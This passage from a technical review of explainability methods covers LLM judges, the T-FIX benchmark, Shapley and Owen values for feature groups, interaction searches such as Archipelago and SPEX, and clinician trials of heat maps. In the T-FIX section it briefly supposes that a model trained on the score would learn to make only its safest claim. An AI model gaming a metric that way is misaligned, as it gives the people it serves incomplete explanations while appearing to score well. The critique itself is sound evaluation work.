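| Suggested by GPT-5.4 after reading 1,504 replies | 42 | 59.9% |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% |

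Twenty-nine readable features predict nearly as well as more than 3,000 hand-built ones, which helps anyone who has to understand the prediction. But all of these methods perform similarly, and each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Reply length alone comes within 3.4 points of the discovered features, and the features GPT-5.4 suggested from general knowledge, without any data, come within 1.4 points.

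Reading the data made the features more varied. Many of the features suggested without data overlapped, so 16 of them carried about as much information as four independent features. The 16 filtered features, scored by comparing pairs, carried about as much as eight.

The persuasive reply scored higher on "Concrete illustration" in 60.4 per cent of the pairs, the highest figure for any feature. But longer replies have more room for examples, and the figure is not adjusted for length. A psychologist could easily take it as evidence that examples persuade people, when some of the effect may come from length.

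These features are also not feature groups in the sense used so far, because each one is a name with a score for the whole text. No mask shows which words are the concrete illustration. The judge must give a short phrase of evidence for every difference it names, which could help to locate the words, but the phrase may be a description instead of a quotation. The choice model needs only verdicts, so in principle the same procedure would work for pairs of X-rays if the judge can read them reliably.

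### Auditing a model that grades essays

A variant of the method explains a language model's own decisions. The judge first decides which of two student essays is better overall and then lists the qualities in which the winner is ahead. In the choice model, the overall verdict depends on the sum of the differences across all features:

$$P(\text{first essay wins}) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_k \Delta_k + \beta\Bigr)$$

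Each essay's total score is then exactly the sum of its scores for qualities such as organisation and sentence control. Arnaudo and colleagues tried this with four judges from different companies and two collections of 100 essays. The totals ranked the essays much as human graders had, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.92 for essays by learners of English and 0.77 to 0.86 for persuasive essays.

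The judges largely agreed on which qualities mattered but not on how much they mattered. For the persuasive essays, one judge's scores for control of sentences were more than two and a half times as spread out as another's. Position bias was negligible for the cover letters but could be severe for the essays, with estimates of up to 2.6 in either direction. At 2.6, a judge comparing two equally good essays picks the one in the favoured position 93 per cent of the time.

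The agreement with human graders is on total scores, so it doesn't show that the named qualities are the ones a teacher would use. The learners' essays come with human scores on six separate aspects of language, which would allow a direct check. The judge gives its verdict before its reasons, so it may not have used the reasons it lists.

### Scoring explanations written in prose

When a doctor asks a language model whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the model gives an answer and a paragraph of reasons. FIXScore can't evaluate that paragraph because it only scores masks. Havaldar and colleagues therefore built T-FIX, which measures how much a written explanation relies on what experts consider relevant. It keeps all six of Jin and colleagues' tasks except the chest X-rays, and adds predictions of sepsis and cardiac arrest.

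The standard for each task is a list of 6 to 19 written criteria. OpenAI's o3 model drafted the lists from the research literature, with citations. An expert in each field then removed wrong items, added missing ones and checked that colleagues would accept the result. The experts left about 90 per cent of the criteria unchanged.

Written criteria can express things that the original benchmark's formulas could not. The rule for mass maps ignored whether dark pixels formed a region, whereas one written criterion covers the size and frequency of voids, and another covers how well the cosmic web is connected. But some criteria fit their task badly. One surgical criterion tells surgeons to change the operation if inflammation hides the anatomy, which doesn't identify a safe place to cut in the image. One sepsis criterion is that doctors have already ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, so an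 explanation can get the top score by pointing out that someone else suspects an infection.

GPT-5-mini does the grading, in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into claims that each express one idea.
2. It removes claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction.
3. For each criterion, it collects the remaining claims that relate to it. A claim can belong to several groups or none.
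4. It rates each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

Each claim then gets the highest rating among the groups it belongs to. Removed claims and claims without a group get 0. The score is the average over all claims.

Suppose a model explains a high risk of sepsis with five claims:

- The patient's temperature is 39°C.
- The patient's heart rate is 115.
- The patient is elderly.
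- The patient seems distressed.
- The infection probably began in the lungs.

One criterion requires at least two signs of inflammation from a list that includes fever and a fast heartbeat. The first two claims meet it together, so each gets 1. "Elderly" only partly matches a criterion that specifies an age of 65 or over, so it gets 0.5. Distress matches no criterion, so it gets 0. The filter removes the guess about the lungs because nothing in the record supports it, so that also gets 0. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5.

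The first version of T-FIX rated every claim separately, and the experts objected that medical evidence often matters only in combination. Rated separately, the temperature and the heart rate would probably have got 0.5 each, for a total of 0.3. But grouping can give a weak claim full marks because of stronger claims in its group. Havaldar and colleagues made this more likely by prompting GPT-5-mini to be generous when forming groups.

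The score doesn't reward completeness. If the model had written only "The patient is 81 years old", that claim would match the age criterion completely and the explanation would score 1. A doctor would surely prefer the five claims, which include the fever and the heart rate. The benchmark limited this problem by requiring three to five sentences, but a model trained to maximise the score would soon learn to make only its safest claim.

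Havaldar and colleagues separately measure coverage, meaning how evenly the explanations for a whole task draw on its criteria. Coverage was more even in politeness and emotion, where scores are high, than in surgery and cardiac arrest. They suggest that better explanations may need a wider range of criteria. However, politeness and emotion also have by far the longest lists, with 19 and 18 criteria. A longer list raises the highest possible value of their measure and gives each claim more chances to match a criterion.

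### Six models on seven tasks

In January 2026, Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 100 examples per task. They used four prompts, which asked the model to just explain, to reason step by step, to question itself, or to divide the problem into smaller questions. The ranges cover all 24 combinations of model and prompt.

| Task | Criteria | Range of scores | Highest-scoring model |
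|---|---|---|---|
| Mass maps | 6 | 0.626–0.907 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Supernovae | 7 | 0.537–0.891 | GPT-5-mini |
| Politeness | 19 | 0.641–0.898 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Emotion | 18 | 0.655–0.916 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 9 | 0.506–0.772 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Cardiac arrest | 10 | 0.221–0.675 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Sepsis | 9 | 0.300–0.562 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Scores are clearly lower in medicine. Havaldar and colleagues attribute this to the harder reasoning that medicine requires, though the medical criteria are also stricter. Many of the sepsis criteria contain exact thresholds, while one of the emotion criteria is only whether the overall tone is pleasant or unpleasant. All six models now have successors, and no scores for those seem to have been published, so the table doesn't show how well current models do.

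Havaldar and colleagues conclude that elaborate prompts help in some cases and hurt in others, but the prompt that makes a model question itself lowered the score in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and task, compared with the plain request. A likely reason is that self-questioning adds doubts and open questions to the explanation, which the filter removes as speculative and which then count as 0. If so, T-FIX penalises a model for expressing uncertainty that a doctor might want to know about.

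Good explanations often came with wrong answers. GPT-5-mini had the highest explanation score for supernovae, 0.891, but with the same prompt it classified only 19 per cent of the objects correctly. Within each task, higher-scoring explanations were rarely much more likely to accompany a right answer. A weak correlation remains possible, because with 100 examples the analysis had an 86 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52 per cent chance for one of 0.2.

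The labels for cardiac arrest may hide such a link. An example counts as positive if at least three vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, went out of range within two minutes, whether or not the patient's heart stopped. The criteria, however, describe the warning signs of an actual arrest.

For surgery, the models had to explain their predictions and also list which of 144 squares in the image were safe or unsafe to cut, so their explanations can be compared with the areas they marked. With the plain prompt, GPT-5-mini's explanations had a T-FIX score of 0.757, while the IoU of its squares with the surgeons' areas was 0.149. The best IoU for any model and prompt was 0.303. The models could write about the anatomy much as a surgeon would but could not show where it was, so a mask is still needed even when the T-FIX score is high.

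### How far to trust the grading

Havaldar and colleagues checked the grading on 35 explanations, five per task. Two annotators reviewed each one, giving full credit for a correct step and half credit for a borderline one.

| Step | Items checked | Accuracy | Agreement (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 35 | 0.943 | 0.717 |
| Filtering and grouping | 295 | 0.871 | 0.402 |
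| Rating against the criteria | 211 | 0.923 | 0.405 |

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A kappa of 0.4 alongside an accuracy above 0.9 is low partly because the accuracy is high. If two annotators each approve 90 per cent of the ratings, they will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.4 means they agree 89 per cent of the time. However, they often disagree about which ratings are wrong.

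Two other problems are more serious. The experts briefed the annotators, who were machine learning PhD students and co-authors of the paper, so the accuracies don't measure agreement with surgeons or astronomers. The first version of the paper also reports identical accuracies and kappas for an earlier pipeline that used GPT-4o and had no grouping step, so the figures probably describe that pipeline and not the one that produced the scores for the six models.

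The experts reviewed some of the ratings in interviews and agreed with most of them, especially where a claim described something obvious, such as a "thank you" or a bright peak in a map. They thought the grader's ratings were too high when the meaning depended on context. For example, it gave full marks to the claim that "we" in a message conveyed solidarity, although the word referred to an institution. It also gave full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supported one type of supernova, although many short-lived events fade that way.

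The choice of grader also affects the results. On the mass maps, the six models averaged 0.82 with GPT-5-mini as the grader, 0.65 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.58 with Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model assigned it. The rankings are only partly consistent across graders, although Havaldar and colleagues consider them robust. All three graders rank the two Claude models last on the mass maps, but for surgery GPT-5.2 Pro ranks first with Qwen, second with Gemini and last with GPT-5-mini.

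### Whether a model's draft favours models

Language models learn from much the same books and papers, so a list that o3 drafted probably contains what other language models would also mention. Their explanations could then score well because they resemble o3's draft. This would not matter if experts would have written the same list themselves, which may be why they left 90 per cent of it unchanged. But experts can accept a plausible item more easily than they can notice a missing one, and an astronomer who relies on a cue that rarely appears in print might never think of adding it.

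OpenAI's models came first in only two of the seven tasks, so the results don't clearly show that they benefited most from having o3 write the drafts and GPT-5-mini do the grading. Comparing models with each other would not reveal an advantage that all language models share. To detect one, researchers could ask a second group of experts to write criteria without seeing a draft, then score the same explanations against both lists. They could also run explanations written by doctors through the pipeline. If experienced doctors scored below the models on sepsis, the problem would more likely be the criteria or the grader than the doctors' explanations.

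The low medical scores show that having a model draft the criteria doesn't guarantee other models high scores. Expert involvement still matters, but Havaldar and colleagues make it optional in their instructions for adding a new field. Without it, one language model would write the criteria, a second would write the explanation and a third would grade it. The score would then measure how well language models agree.

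## Assigning importance to a group

A surgeon who has masks of the liver and the gallbladder still needs to know how much each organ contributed to a prediction. Sum-of-Parts builds these contributions into the prediction, but for most models someone has to calculate them afterwards. They can add up the scores of the pixels in each mask or score the whole mask as one unit, and these two methods can give different numbers even if both calculations are correct.

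### Three features that only work together

SHAP's scores are *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, minus its output when none are. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

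The last bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose the output is 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. A feature then changes the output only if it is added last. For feature 1, the only nonzero term is $S = \{2, 3\}$, with a weight of 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3. The other two features also get 1/3 each, so features 1 and 2 together get 2/3.

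If features 1 and 2 are two halves of one organ, it may make more sense to let them join as a single player. That leaves two players, each of which joins last half the time, so the organ and feature 3 each get 1/2.

The *Owen value* keeps the organ's 1/2 and divides it between the two halves. It averages only over orders in which a group's members join consecutively, which here are 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Feature 3 comes last in two of these orders, and features 1 and 2 come last in one each, so their Owen values are 1/2 for feature 3 and 1/4 each for features 1 and 2. The members' Owen values always add up to the group's Shapley value, as *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains.

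Simpler scores include the drop in the model's output when a group is removed from the full input, and the output when only that group is present.

| Calculation | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/3 | How much credit do these features get if each counts separately? |
| Shapley value of the group | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much credit does this unit get among the other units? |
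| Owen values | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1/2 | How does the unit's credit divide among its members? |
| Removal from the full input | 1 | 1 | How much does the output fall without them? |
| Presence alone | 0 | 0 | What do they achieve by themselves? |

Summing the features' values suits features that are separate pieces of evidence, such as three laboratory tests. For an organ, valuing the group as a unit is usually better, because the sum depends on how finely a program cut the image. For example, if a prediction requires all nine pieces of a liver and one instrument, the liver gets 9/10 by the sum and 1/2 as a unit.

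Owen values are useful when a reader wants scores for both groups and the features within them. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses them to explain forecasts of electricity load. The method first treats the past week's load as one feature, alongside outside influences, and then divides its score among the seven days. However, features with identical roles can get different scores, like the 1/4 and 1/2 above. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such scores, lists this as a violation of symmetry.

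Grouping also reduces computation. *ShapBPT* (2026), which applies Owen values to nested image regions, gives an example with six features in groups of two, three and one. The Owen value of the first feature is a weighted sum of eight differences, compared with 32 for its Shapley value.

The sum and the group's own value differ only when features interact across the boundary of a group, but neither shows the kind of interaction. If the output were 1 whenever at least one of the three features was present, the first three rows of the table would be the same, although the features would be substitutes for one another. The last two rows would swap values, to 0 for removal and 1 for presence alone. It is therefore worth reporting at least one of these two values alongside a Shapley value.

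### Groups that overlap or leave features out

Expert groups don't always divide the input neatly. A gene may belong to several biological pathways or to none on the list. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proposed two rules for this. If every gene belongs to exactly one group, a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Otherwise, the genes without a pathway form a residual group, and all the sums are multiplied by one factor so that they add up to the right total:

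$$\phi_G = \sum_{i \in G}\phi_i \;\times\; \frac{\text{total over all genes}}{\text{total over all groups}}$$

The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would push the total further off.

Suppose genes A, B, C and D contribute 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. One pathway contains A and B, another contains B and C, and D forms its own group. The group sums are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2 rather than 1 because B is counted twice. Dividing each sum by 1.2 gives 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. This reduces D's score by a sixth, even though D belongs to no other group.

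Negative contributions cause a worse problem. If A, B and C contribute 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the total is 0.2, but the two pathways (A with B, and B with C) sum to 0.1 and −0.3, which add up to −0.2. The factor is then −1, so the pathway that raised the prediction appears to have lowered it, and vice versa. Giving each pathway half of B's contribution avoids this and yields 0.3 and −0.1. Chen and colleagues mention weighting the members of a group as a possible extension but do not test it.

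The paper applies its rule to a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from gene activity, and cites earlier studies that linked the highest-scoring pathways to the disease. It does not report searching for studies of low-scoring pathways, which might also have been linked to the disease.

### How Archipelago finds features that interact

In these examples, the groups came from outside the model. Archipelago, one of the methods in the FIX results, instead forms groups from features that affect the output jointly. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe how it works:

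1. It takes two features and runs the model with both present, with only the first, with only the second and with neither.
2. It calculates f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither) and squares the result. This is 0 if the two effects simply add up.
3. It does this once with the rest of the input intact and once with the rest replaced by a neutral baseline, such as black pixels, and averages the two results.
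4. After testing every pair, it keeps a chosen number of the strongest pairs and merges those that share a feature.

For the review classifier that needs both "not" and "good", step 2 gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If each word added 0.5 on its own, step 2 would give 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

Merging pairs works because features that interact as a larger set also interact in pairs, but pairwise interactions don't imply a larger one. If a model adds the product of features 1 and 2 to the product of features 2 and 3, Archipelago merges all three, although no three-way interaction exists. The square in step 2 also removes the interaction's sign, so Archipelago groups features that duplicate each other as well as features that only have an effect together.

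Archipelago scores a group by its presence alone, as in the last row of the table. Tsang and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings of phrases in film reviews. Among the most extreme scores, the correlation was 0.836, against 0.794 for the next best method. The annotators had supplied the phrases, so this comparison supports the scoring formula but doesn't test the groups that Archipelago finds. When Tsang and colleagues used Archipelago to explain a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays, the groups tended to include the large blood vessels near the heart. A radiologist would look for pneumonia mainly in the lungs, so the classifier may have been using a shortcut.

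The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features, because each pair of features needs one new run in each of the two contexts. Runs that change a single feature are reused across pairs. For $p$ features, the total is $p^2 + p + 2$ runs, or 2,552 for 50 superpixels and about a million for 1,000 words.

### Cheaper searches

Most possible interactions have almost no effect, and newer methods use this to avoid testing every pair. SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, introduced for language models, writes the output as a sum with one term for every set of features:

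$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of words left visible, and $F(T)$ is the strength of the term for the set $T$. Hiding or restoring a word flips the sign of every term whose set contains it. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide, so that the pattern of sign flips reveals which words belong to a strong term.

By its formula, SPEX needs about 38,000 model runs for 1,000 features, compared with about a million for Archipelago. With 100 features, however, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs and Archipelago only 10,102. SPEX does a broader search with its runs, looking for interactions among up to about five features in many different contexts.

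In one test of SPEX, a language model answered a question from 128 sentences, and the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if many interactions matter at once, and that reading the results by hand is slow. The interactions can also overlap, so someone still has to turn them into feature groups.

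*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold for equally accurate explanations. The method builds on the observation that strong interactions usually come with strong interactions among their subsets. The three-feature example is an extreme case, because its sum has eight terms, one for each subset, all of size 1/8. Decision trees learn such patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on a sample of masked texts and then extracts the interactions from the trees. Total time fell by less, a factor of about three for film reviews and five for captioned images. Long texts still need many runs, nearly 37,000 for a 512-word review at the largest setting tested.

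*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) calculates the interaction scores directly from the trees. KernelSHAP-IQ, which does not use trees, did better only when it could run the model often enough.

For images, *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives, which show how the effect of one pixel changes with another. It starts from an important pixel in a region found by Segment Anything and adds the pixels that interact with it most strongly. This requires access to the model's internals and takes more computation than first derivatives. The scores also can't be negative, so a surgeon couldn't use them to tell a group that supports "safe to cut" from one that counts against it.

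Explanations with a mathematical guarantee take far longer to compute. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) measured the time for additive models that predict bicycle rentals. The average time per explanation rose from 243 seconds with interactions of two features to 914 seconds with three. With four, only 31.8 per cent of the cases produced a usable explanation within an hour.

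### When weak features matter together

A *generalized additive model* adds up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. Without those extra terms, a group's contribution for one patient is simply the sum of its members' contributions. Its importance across many patients is less simple, because contributions can reinforce each other or cancel out. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, define it as

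$$I_G = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in G} f_i(t_i)\Bigr|,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of patients in the training data and $f_i(t_i)$ is the contribution of feature $i$ for patient $t$. The order of the steps matters. The formula adds up the contributions for each patient first and only then removes the sign.

Suppose a model predicts patients' risk from their age, their medication and five questions about stress, which each patient tends to answer similarly. Older patients have a higher risk, but they also take more medication, which lowers the risk.

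| | Each stress question | All five | Age | Medication | Age and medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, stressed patient | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Younger, relaxed patient | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Importance | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The stress questions rank last as single features, but together they matter more than age. Age and medication are relevant even though their joint importance is 0. Changing the older patient's medication value to the younger patient's would raise the score by 0.8.

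The first pattern appeared in a study of depressive symptoms in young people, with 1,396 visits by 521 participants. The model used one group of 23 brain network measures from MRI scans and eight groups containing 131 other measures. Emotional stability was the most important single feature, but five of the nine groups were more important. Life events and trauma ranked first, although only five of that group's features were among the top 20. The brain networks ranked seventh among the groups, but were more important than any feature except emotional stability.

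Other definitions ranked the groups somewhat differently. Tests of reasoning and memory came third by this definition, but fifth and seventh by two methods that shuffle a group's values and measure the loss of accuracy. Bosschieter and colleagues prefer their own ranking because it fits the literature on depression better, but that is weak evidence for their formula. Their method has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a tenth as long as one of the shuffling methods on six of seven test datasets.

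Their second study predicted which of 105,336 hip replacement patients in Pennsylvania would die within 90 days of surgery. A group of neighbourhood features, such as income, education and internet access, was about eight times as important as race and more important than age and sex combined.

This comparison needs caution because it sets a whole group against single features, and even unrelated contributions add up. Sixteen independent features that each contribute +0.1 or −0.1 at random have a joint importance of about 0.31. Race and neighbourhood are also likely to be correlated, and this kind of model splits a shared signal between correlated features, so the neighbourhood's importance may include some of what race could predict. Only 0.3 per cent of the patients (roughly 316 people) died, so some of the neighbourhood curves may fit chance patterns in the training data. Shuffling the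 neighbourhood data among patients, retraining the model and measuring the group's importance again would show how much of that importance could be due to chance.

The printed formula also leaves out the terms for pairs. A group that matters only through an interaction, like "not" and "good", would have an importance of 0.

### Choices to make before looking at the scores

Researchers should fix the groups before they see any scores. In the three-feature example, anyone who wanted feature 3 to look more important could raise its score from 1/3 to 1/2 by merging the other two. Researchers using Archipelago should also fix the number of pairs to keep in advance. Tsang and colleagues kept three pairs for sentences and five for X-rays.

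A report should also state what replaced the removed features, because this baseline affects how important each feature appears. Chen and colleagues explained a prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When the baseline was the general population, his age and sex mattered a great deal. When it was other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. A doctor advising him would probably want the second comparison. For images, a black baseline gives black objects almost no importance, since replacing black pixels with black changes nothing. Chen and colleagues reduced this bias by averaging over 1,000 training images instead.

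It helps to repeat the calculation with a few other reasonable groupings. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings aren't directly comparable, so a drop from 0.4 to 0.3 doesn't by itself mean that an organ matters less. The order of the organs is more informative. If the gallbladder ranks above the liver when the background is one group but below it when the background is split into ten, the surgeon should see both results.

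## Testing whether experts can use the result

Feature groups with importance scores need three separate tests, because an explanation can do perfectly on one and fail the other two. *Alignment* is whether the groups match what experts, such as radiologists, recognise, *faithfulness* is whether the model relied on the groups, and *usefulness* is whether seeing them improves an expert's work.

### A perfect mask and the wrong reason

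Suppose a hospital's intensive care unit takes chest X-rays with a portable machine that prints a small marker in the corner of every image. Many patients in the unit have pneumonia, so a model trained on the hospital's images learns to rely on the marker. For one patient, the model gives a 90 per cent probability of pneumonia, and the explanation highlights an area that exactly matches a radiologist's outline of the lungs.

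The mask has an IoU of 1, so its alignment is perfect. But the explanation isn't faithful, because the model would have given nearly the same probability for any lungs next to that marker. It may also do harm, because a radiologist who sees the lungs highlighted will assume that the model found something there. The next patient from intensive care will also get a probability of about 90 per cent, even with healthy lungs.

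Published work sometimes draws conclusions from alignment alone. *EnsembleSkinNet*, which presents a skin cancer classifier, reports an "Explainability Accuracy" of 93.6 per cent, the share of images in which a heat map overlapped a dermatologist's outline of the lesion with an IoU of at least 0.7. The paper concludes that the model's visual reasoning matches an expert's, but this conclusion also requires evidence that the heat map shows what the classifier used.

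Poor alignment is just as ambiguous. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which many heat-map methods located abnormalities in medical images less well than networks built for that purpose. A heat map that misses the pneumonia may come from a bad method, or from a good method applied to a model that relied on the marker. That work also found that many of these maps barely depend on the model they are supposed to explain, so comparing them with radiologists' marks could not have shown what the model relied on.

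### Removing groups and putting them back

Researchers usually test faithfulness with the same two tests they used to compare segmenters. A *deletion test* removes groups in their claimed order of importance, which should make the output fall early, so a lower average output is better. An *insertion test* adds the groups to a blank image in the same order, and there a higher average is better.

The X-ray example has four groups: the lungs, the heart, the marker and everything else. The table compares the misleading explanation, which ranks the lungs first, with one that ranks the marker first. The outputs are invented.

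| Claimed order | Output during deletion | Average | Output during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, heart, marker, rest | 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Marker, lungs, heart, rest | 0.90, 0.15, 0.13, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.72 |

The second explanation does better on both tests, although no radiologist would call the marker a sign of pneumonia. It can only do so if the groups cover the whole image. An evaluator who tested only the organs would find that removing them changes almost nothing, but would not learn why. The groups must therefore include one for everything outside the expert features.

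The main weakness of these tests is that masked inputs, such as an image with the lungs greyed out, are unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the model may have relied on the lungs, or it may respond unpredictably to masked regions. A lung-shaped mask also still shows the outline of the lungs. The result also depends on what fills the masked region, as Sokol and Flach's picture of a dog showed.

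Removing random areas of the same size shows how much of the fall comes from damage to the image alone. A change that could occur in reality is a better test. For example, an evaluator could paste the marker onto X-rays of healthy patients from other wards and check whether the probability of pneumonia rises. Retraining the model on masked images would include such holes in its training data, but it would produce a different model, which might not rely on the marker.

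### What trials with experts have found

To show that an explanation is useful, a study has to compare it with the prediction alone, because the prediction already helps. The comparison also must not give the explanation an unfair advantage. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, but some of that gain could have come from reading the images twice.

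A stronger design assigns people to the two conditions at random. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that did this. Factory workers at Siemens looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and half also saw a heat map.

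*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that names the characteristics dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles and marks the region where it detects them. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. The explanations in their study showed parts of training images that resembled parts of the new image.

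In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 other studies involving clinicians. In one of the studies they judged most reliable, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with and without heat maps. The table gives average accuracy, except for the ultrasound study, where it gives average error.

| Study | Participants | Explanation | Prediction alone | With explanation |
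|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | 48 factory workers | heat map | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | heat map | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 76 dermatologists | named features and regions | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Neurosurgeons, in Ud Din and colleagues | 35 neurosurgeons | heat map | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | similar image parts | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

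The last two differences are not statistically significant. The radiologists' gain of 4.7 points is significant, though its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.3. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4 per cent of the lesions, but the group without heat maps flagged about 32 per cent of the clear images, compared with 23 per cent for the group with heat maps.

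Heat maps probably help most when the difficulty is finding something small. A worker who looks at the highlighted area can see whether a component is missing. A neurosurgeon can already see the tumour and has to judge its grade, and a coloured patch does little to help with that. If heat maps mainly help people find things, a plain box from a lesion detector might have helped the radiologists just as much, even if it did not explain the score. Senoner and colleagues did not test this.

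The dermatologists' gain is less certain. They diagnosed the same 16 images in both phases and always saw the explanations in the second, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain of 2.8 points is about half an image per dermatologist.

In the ultrasound study, the average hides even more variation between participants. When explanations appeared, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent, while another's fell from 97 to 69. Neither experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve. Evaluators can use those reports, but they come too late to help decide who should get explanations.

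Evidence for explanations in experts' own terms is promising but limited. Ud Din and colleagues compare studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly. In another, seven radiologists who used an interactive system based on clinical concepts reported better understanding and scored lesions more accurately, but the two studies had different designs. Only six of the 51 studies tested concepts, and the median study had ten clinicians.

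### Liking an explanation is not the same as benefiting from it

Most studies ask clinicians for their opinion, which is quick and often gives flattering results. Of the 33 studies that measured understanding directly, 25 reported a benefit. However, one of the more reliable studies in the review found that 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood what they saw. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, participants became more confident with explanations, but their estimates did not improve significantly.

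Experts' opinions can still help researchers choose what to test. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery with AI-drawn outlines of the anatomy, along with hand-made mock-ups of five kinds of explanation. A map of how certain the AI was about each area scored 4.18 out of 5 for satisfaction, and a map of the areas it relied on scored lowest, at 3.62. Surgeons who already have outlines of the anatomy apparently want to know where those outlines might be wrong.

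Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about X-rays. Heat maps scored 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, below the 3.24 for no explanation, while a box combined with a written report scored 4.18. Half of the diagnoses participants saw were deliberately wrong. Even with the box and report, 32 per cent of participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20 per cent were partly false.

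### When the prediction is wrong

An explanation should make experts more willing to accept right predictions and less willing to accept wrong ones. Nicolson and colleagues call this *appropriate reliance*, and define it by whether the model or the person was closer to the truth. Suppose a foetus is 210 days old and a sonographer first estimates 190. The sonographer should move towards a model estimate of 205, which is closer to the true age, but not towards one of 240, which is further from it.

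The *weight of advice* measures how far the person moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A sonographer who changes an estimate from 190 to 199 after seeing a prediction of 205 has a weight of 9/15, or 0.6. The average weight in the study was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, and the share of appropriate decisions rose from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent. Neither change was significant.

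Senoner and colleagues' two experiments gave opposite results on whether heat maps help experts overrule an AI's errors. Factory workers overruled 96.9 per cent of the errors with heat maps and 86.4 per cent without them. Radiologists overruled only 50.8 per cent with heat maps, compared with 57.7 per cent without them. The radiologists with heat maps also followed more of the AI's correct predictions, so the heat maps seem to have made them agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the X-rays, which is too few to reliably measure how often radiologists overrule its errors.

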